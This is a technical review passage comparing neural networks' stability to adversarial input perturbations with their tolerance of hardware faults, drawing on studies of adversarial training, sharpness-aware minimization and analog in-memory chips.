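Exact verification of ReLU networks is computationally hard in the worst case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that this hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights and persists when the weights contain noise with a scale of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

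Faults in several parameters at once add a further difficulty because the number of combinations grows quickly. BFAVerifier handles one faulty parameter at a time, and the larger of the two MNIST networks in the table has 8.4 billion pairs of parameters.

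## Whether stability to input perturbations predicts tolerance of hardware faults

Stability to input perturbations cannot predict tolerance of hardware faults in general, because two networks can give the same output for every input and still react very differently to the same fault. A reliable prediction would be useful, since checking every possible fault is slow even for small networks, while an engineer can measure input stability without changing the weights.

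### The same function with different weights

The simplest example is El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's duplication from the previous section, which replaces every hidden neuron with two copies whose outgoing weights are halved. The scores stay the same for every input, and so do the margin, the distance to the boundary, the Lipschitz constant and the accuracy under any attack on the input. But when one copy crashes, the next layer loses only half of what it would lose if the original neuron crashed.

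In the toy network, the input (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) gives class A a score of 0.7 and class B a score of 0.8. All of B's score comes from neuron u.

| Copies of u | Loss in B's score from one crash | Label after one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | A |
| 2 | 0.4 | A |
| 9 | 0.089 | B |

With nine copies, the label survives any single crash. But if each neuron crashes with probability 10%, a larger network also has more crashes. The label at this input then changes 10% of the time with one copy of u and 19% with two, because losing either copy is enough. With 1,000 copies it changes less than 1% of the time, because B must lose 12.5% of its score for the label to change, and the share of crashed copies is usually close to 10%. Duplication can therefore raise or lower fault tolerance without changing stability to input perturbations.

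Duplication gives little protection against bit flips in 32-bit weights because one flip can still make a halved weight enormous. Hong and colleagues found no benefit from doubling layer width.

Dividing u's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 also preserves the function. At the grey input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), errors of up to 0.05 in u's incoming weights can raise B's score from 0.5 to 0.575 in the original network, which is still below A's 0.7. In the rescaled network, the same errors are half as large as the weights and can raise B's score to 1.25, which is above A's.

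Rescaling matters only for errors whose size doesn't depend on the weights. A weight stuck at zero loses its whole contribution at any scale. Stutz and colleagues point out that rescaling also doesn't change the relative damage from a bit flip in 8-bit storage.

A score calculated only from a network's inputs and outputs therefore cannot determine its fault tolerance. In practice, networks that are more stable to input perturbations could still tolerate faults better, because training sets the weights and may improve both properties. Training may also improve one while worsening the other.

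### Reasons to expect a link

An input error and a fault in an early layer both pass through the later layers, so a network that amplifies one tends to amplify the other. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes quantization methods that limit the Lipschitz constant to stop such errors from growing.

Stability to input perturbations only partly predicts tolerance of hardware faults. In the three-layer chain from the previous section, with weights 2, 3 and 4, an input error grows by a factor of 24, while an error in the second neuron's output grows by a factor of 4. If the first weight is halved, an input error grows by a factor of only 12, but the second neuron's error still grows by a factor of 4. That error is now twice as large relative to the chain's output, because the output has halved.

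A larger margin should help against both input errors and faults, as long as training doesn't achieve it just by scaling up the scores.

Training on noisy inputs gives another reason to expect a link. For a linear model with output w·x, target y and squared error, adding noise η with standard deviation σ to each input has the same average effect as a penalty on large weights:

average of (w·(x + η) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖₂².

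Suppose two pixels always have the same value. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give the same output on clean images, but the penalty is σ² for (1, 0) and only 0.5σ² for (0.5, 0.5). Noise therefore favours the even split, which also loses only half its output if one weight is stuck at zero.

In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) start from this equivalence between input noise and the Tikhonov regularization penalty, and ask whether adversarial perturbations bring the same benefit. Galloway and colleagues had already described adversarial perturbations as external faults, as opposed to internal faults such as lost neurons, but tested only the external kind.

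### Experiments with adversarially trained networks

Duddu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training lowers fault tolerance. They used TRADES, which trains a network with the ordinary loss plus a penalty for the largest KL divergence found between its predictions on clean and perturbed inputs. They fixed randomly chosen parameters of a CIFAR-10 network at zero. As the share of faulty parameters rose from 50% to 90%, the adversarially trained network lost 26.93 percentage points of accuracy, while a network with Tikhonov regularization lost 1.14.

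This comparison doesn't include an ordinary network. Regularization should improve fault tolerance, so the difference may come partly from an unusually tolerant baseline. The figures also leave out the damage from the first 50% of faults. A network already performing at chance with 50% faults would lose almost no more accuracy by 90%.

Most of Duddu and colleagues' other evidence doesn't involve faults. They use the generalization gap, which is accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on the test images, as a stand-in for fault tolerance. Their reason is that earlier research found that better generalization and better fault tolerance go together. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

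| Data and network | Ordinary | Tikhonov | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 9.26 | 6.95 | 17.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 8.60 | 3.29 | 8.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 8.01 | 4.90 | 8.86 |

Compared with ordinary training, TRADES widened the gap by less than one point on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it nearly doubled the gap with ε = 8/255, but with ε = 2/255 the gap was 8.19 points, smaller than the ordinary network's. By Duddu and colleagues' measure, adversarial training with the smaller ε therefore improved fault tolerance.

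Random noise produced a similar pattern on a small artificial task, telling apart points from two circles. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 narrowed the gap from 24.3 to 22.9 percentage points, and noise of 0.5 widened it to 29.0. The reported percentages suggest a test set of only 70 points, in which case the improvement comes from a single test point.

The gap is a poor stand-in for fault tolerance because duplicating neurons changes fault tolerance without changing accuracy on any image. The same objection applies to Duddu and colleagues' theorem about differential privacy, a method that adds noise to the training gradients to limit what a network reveals about any one training example. They prove an upper limit on the gap and present it as a limit on fault tolerance, but their proof doesn't cover weight failures. With their strictest privacy setting, a Fashion-MNIST network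 had a gap of 0.75 points, compared with 7.14 for ordinary training, but its test accuracy was 76.09% instead of 89.92%.

Tsai and colleagues attacked inputs and weights together. Their MNIST networks had four fully connected layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, or about 111,000 weights. They used a version of PGD that adjusted every pixel and weight for 100 steps, with separate limits for pixels (ε_x) and weights (ε_w). They measured accuracy for many combinations of the two limits and used the area under the resulting surface as an overall score.

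The adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one when the attack changed only the weights. A network trained against weight changes was only slightly better than the ordinary one at resisting input perturbations. Tsai and colleagues combined adversarial training with a penalty taken from the weight terms of their margin bound. The best version scored about 24% higher than adversarial training alone. It also beat a network trained with penalties for both inputs and weights but without adversarial examples.

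The attack makes small, worst-case changes to all the weights at once, which is different from a crash or a random bit flip. It also uses the same ε_w for every network, so the result may partly reflect the scale of the weights. If adversarial training shrank one layer's weights, the same ε_w would be a larger relative error in that layer.

In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (August 2026), Dangarikar and Merkel returned to stuck-at-zero faults and included an ordinary network for comparison. They used a small MNIST network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The adversarially trained version began to lose accuracy at a lower fault rate than the ordinary one, and the gap in accuracy became noticeable above 20% faults.

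They also pruned the adversarially trained networks, retrained them, and injected faults into the remaining weights. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on clean images over five runs.

| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% faults | 80% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35% ± 0.16 | 70.41% ± 31.10 | 11.80% ± 0.39 |
| 20% | 98.35% ± 0.12 | 80.89% ± 13.83 | 12.20% ± 1.64 |
| 40% | 98.32% ± 0.15 | 93.60% ± 1.36 | 12.81% ± 2.01 |
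| 60% | 98.39% ± 0.18 | 89.10% ± 7.02 | 11.42% ± 0.13 |
| 80% | 98.33% ± 0.19 | 72.36% ± 16.96 | 12.54% ± 2.11 |

Dangarikar and Merkel expected pruned networks to be more fragile, because a pruned network depends more on each remaining weight, but they found no consistent effect. The mean of 70.41% has a standard error of about 14 points, since the standard deviation over five runs is 31 points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much adversarial training reduces fault tolerance, and Dangarikar and Merkel describe the trends as directional.

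Adversarial training also added five epochs (passes through the training images) to the ten of ordinary training. The extra epochs might have lowered fault tolerance even without adversarial images.

Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) made the most informative comparison, in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*. They simulated analog in-memory chips, which store each weight as the conductance of a memory device. Voltages represent the inputs, and the currents through the devices add up to a weighted sum. Wire resistance and other imperfections distort these sums, and the distortion is greater in larger arrays of devices.

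They trained four ordinary networks and sixteen adversarially trained ones, with 10 layers for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy that the networks lost on clean images when they ran on the simulated chips, in percentage points:

| Size of array | Ordinary, average | Adversarially trained, average | Ordinary, largest | Adversarially trained, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
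| 32 × 32 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 5.38 | 12.44 |
| 64 × 64 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 9.83 | 20.12 |

On average, the adversarially trained networks lost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much accuracy as the ordinarily trained ones. Comparing the largest losses exaggerates the difference, because there were four times as many adversarially trained networks and so more chances of an extreme result among them. Unlike Duddu and colleagues' fault test, this one compares adversarial training with ordinary training, and it covers more networks than the MNIST experiments.

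### Testing the explanations

Duddu and colleagues attribute the lower tolerance to overfitting, but overfitting can explain very little of the accuracy loss in Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment. Their unpruned, adversarially trained network lost 28 points of accuracy at 40% faults. Its generalization gap on clean images was at most 1.65 points, because it classified 98.35% of clean test images correctly.

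Another explanation from Duddu and colleagues is that adversarial training spreads the weights over a wider range, so the network depends on a few large ones. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.125 after TRADES and 0.032 with Tikhonov regularization. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 0.179 after TRADES and 0.024 with Tikhonov regularization. But Tikhonov regularization tends to keep weights small, so a difference is unsurprising. Standard deviation also depends on scale. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the standard deviation but not the effect of a weight stuck at zero.

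A better measure would be how evenly the output depends on the weights. Weight clipping improves fault tolerance by making this dependence more even, and the linear model suggests why adversarial training might not do the same. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change w·x by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the two identical pixels, that sum is 1 whether the weights are (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), so adversarial training doesn't favor the even split, although training with random noise does. Deep networks aren't linear, so this is only a possible mechanism.

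Dangarikar and Merkel propose that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images and that faults push it back towards them. Their results partly fit this explanation. At 40% faults, accuracy under PGD fell more than clean accuracy did at all five pruning levels. With 40% of the weights pruned, for example, accuracy under PGD fell by 10.2 points and clean accuracy fell by 4.7.

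But images under attack are already closer to the boundary, so any damage to the network should affect them more. The explanation also doesn't show why an ordinary network would lose less accuracy. Its boundary is usually closer to the images from the start, as Paiton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, so it should lose more if faults moved the boundary equally far in both networks. Dangarikar and Merkel say their results are consistent with their hypothesis but don't prove it.

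Tao and colleagues compared each layer's result on the simulated chip with the exact result, and found that in most of the later layers the error was larger relative to the signal in adversarially trained networks. In their CIFAR-10 networks, ReLU also reduced the length of the activation vector less after adversarial training, which they interpret as letting more noise through. Some differences were small. For example, one measure of how well the signal is preserved between the last two convolutional layers of a CIFAR-100 network averaged 0.1325 for ordinary training and 0.1304 for adversarial training.

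These measurements show where the errors grow but not why training produces such weights. Tao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training often ends at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss considerably, and that ordinary training reaches a flatter one.

### Flat minima and training on weight errors

Flat minima might also create a positive link between the two kinds of stability. *SAMSON* (2022) cites research that connects flat minima with robustness to adversarial inputs, and studies whether they also improve robustness to hardware noise. If they do both, training for flatness could improve both kinds of stability.

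Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, tested two ways of finding flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles FGSM applied to the weights. At each training step, the engineer

1. moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest,
2. computes the gradient of the loss there,
3. returns to the original weights and uses that gradient to update them.

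Random weight perturbation works in the same way but replaces the first step with random noise. Jacobson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and added Gaussian noise to its weights at test time. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter (a group of weights that a convolutional layer reuses across the image), so simply rescaling the weights could not reduce its effect. Accuracy on clean images was:

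| Training | No noise | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.31% | 77.24% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.27% | 79.12% | 66.51% | 52.93% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.34% | 71.04% | 50.85% | 19.02% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.05 | 78.69% | 77.65% | 70.43% | 56.55% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.08 | 77.05% | 76.24% | 70.96% | 61.36% |

SAM worked best against weak noise, and random perturbation worked best against strong noise. For random perturbation, the best training noise was always stronger than the test noise. Jacobson and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on the loss on new data. The bound is the sum of the noisy training loss, which grows with the training noise, and a term that shrinks with it. Matching the training noise to the test noise therefore may not minimize the bound.

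With ρ = 0.8, SAM did worse than ordinary training at every noise level. Large perturbations quickly lead to regions so flat that the gradient almost vanishes, and training stalls before the loss is low enough. Starting with small perturbations and increasing them during training reduced this problem. At σ = 0.07, this schedule raised the best SAM result from 53.61% to 60.24% and the best result with random perturbation from 61.36% to 65.27%.

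The advantage also appeared in simulations of two real types of memory. On resistive memory, which has large errors, random perturbation with gradually increasing noise raised accuracy from 65.61% to 74.33%. On a type of flash memory with much smaller errors, SAM with gradually increasing steps raised accuracy from 79.31% to 80.84%.

During ordinary training, accuracy with weight noise peaked and then declined, while accuracy without noise kept rising. The adversarially trained network in Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment may therefore have been less tolerant partly because it trained for five extra epochs.

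Jacobson and colleagues' results also lend some support to the overfitting explanation. When noise was added to the weights of their Tiny ImageNet networks, the network trained with the strongest noise had the highest loss on training images but the best accuracy on test images. A network can therefore overfit in a way that shows up only when its weights change. The generalization gap on clean images, which Duddu and colleagues used, would not necessarily reveal this.

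Training on discrete faults can also improve accuracy when there are no faults. *FAT* (2020) injected errors into the activations during training. On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks had a higher minimum accuracy when one channel (the whole output of one filter) was stuck at a fixed value. Networks trained with low injection rates were also more accurate without faults than a network with standard training, but those trained with a rate of 15% were less accurate.

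All these methods disturb the network's weights or activations during training, and the tests measured tolerance of similar disturbances, so they don't establish that flatness also protects against adversarial inputs. Tsai and colleagues found only a slight benefit against such inputs, but an experiment with a real analog chip gives stronger evidence.

### Attacks on analog chips

Hong and colleagues mention proposals to defend against adversarial inputs by adding Gaussian noise to a network's weights. An analog chip adds such noise in normal operation. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this noise helps, using an IBM chip with phase-change memory. The chip makes errors when it writes the weights, and the stored values then fluctuate each time it uses them.

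They retrained an existing CIFAR-10 network with weight noise to prepare it for the chip. They attacked it with PGD and two gradient-free methods, one that changes square patches and one that changes a single pixel. They considered only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary errors wouldn't count as successful attacks.

The retrained network was harder to attack than the original even when both ran on ordinary hardware without noise, so training for tolerance of weight errors also improved stability to adversarial inputs. This doesn't contradict the experiments with adversarial training, because training for one property can improve the other even if the reverse is false. Random weight noise may, for example, favour spreading the computation evenly across the weights, as input noise does in the linear model.

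The network was even harder to attack on the chip itself, although its accuracy on clean images was 84.31%, about four points below the floating-point network's. In this test, Lammie and colleagues designed the adversarial images on a software model of the chip. They then gave the attacker access to the hardware. The attacker could measure each layer's inputs and outputs, estimate the weights stored on the chip, and use them to compute gradients. These attacks worked better than those designed on the software model, but not as well as attacks on a digital chip. An attacker who also averaged the gradients over many noisy runs might do better.

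Lammie and colleagues used simulations to find out which kind of noise protects best against attacks. They adjusted each kind until it reduced accuracy by the same amount, then repeated the attacks. Noise added to a layer's output gave more protection than noise in the weights. The protection did not depend on whether the noise changed with every operation or was fixed when the weights were written. They also simulated RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, on a task that compares pairs of sentences, and again found that the chip's noise made attacks less successful.

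This protection differs from fault tolerance, because the chip errors that made the network harder to attack also made it less accurate on clean images. Tao and colleagues found both effects in adversarially trained networks, where errors from simulated chips lowered accuracy under weak attacks but raised it under strong ones. The gain reached 20 to 30 points under an attack with square patches and ε = 16/255. Under PGD, accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points, but only when the attack's ε was larger than the one used in training.

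The attackers in these tests designed their perturbations for exact arithmetic, without knowing about the chip's errors. Tao and colleagues cite earlier research in which most of the benefit for ordinary networks disappeared once the attacker had access to the chip. In Lammie and colleagues' tests, the attacker had such access and some of the benefit remained, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the chip and the attack.

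### Faults and networks tested so far

The four comparisons of adversarially trained networks used different errors and baselines:

| Study | Error in the hardware | Data and network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Random parameters stuck at zero | CIFAR-10, nine convolutional layers plus fully connected ones | Tikhonov regularization |
| Tsai and colleagues | Small worst-case changes to all weights | MNIST, four fully connected layers | Ordinary training |
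| Dangarikar and Merkel | Random weights stuck at zero | MNIST, three convolutional layers plus a fully connected one | Ordinary training |
| Tao and colleagues | Simulated analog circuit errors | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks with 10 and 20 layers | Ordinary training |

Fault tolerance was lower after adversarial training in all four experiments, so the effect is probably not specific to one type of fault. But all the networks were small image classifiers, and none of the experiments used bit flips, the usual model of errors in digital memory.

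The result for bit flips could depend on the number format. In 32-bit networks, a single flip can make a weight so large that the sharpness of the minimum hardly matters. In 8-bit networks, a flip changes a weight far less, so the damage depends much more on how evenly the network relies on its weights. Any harm from adversarial training should therefore be easier to detect in 8-bit networks.
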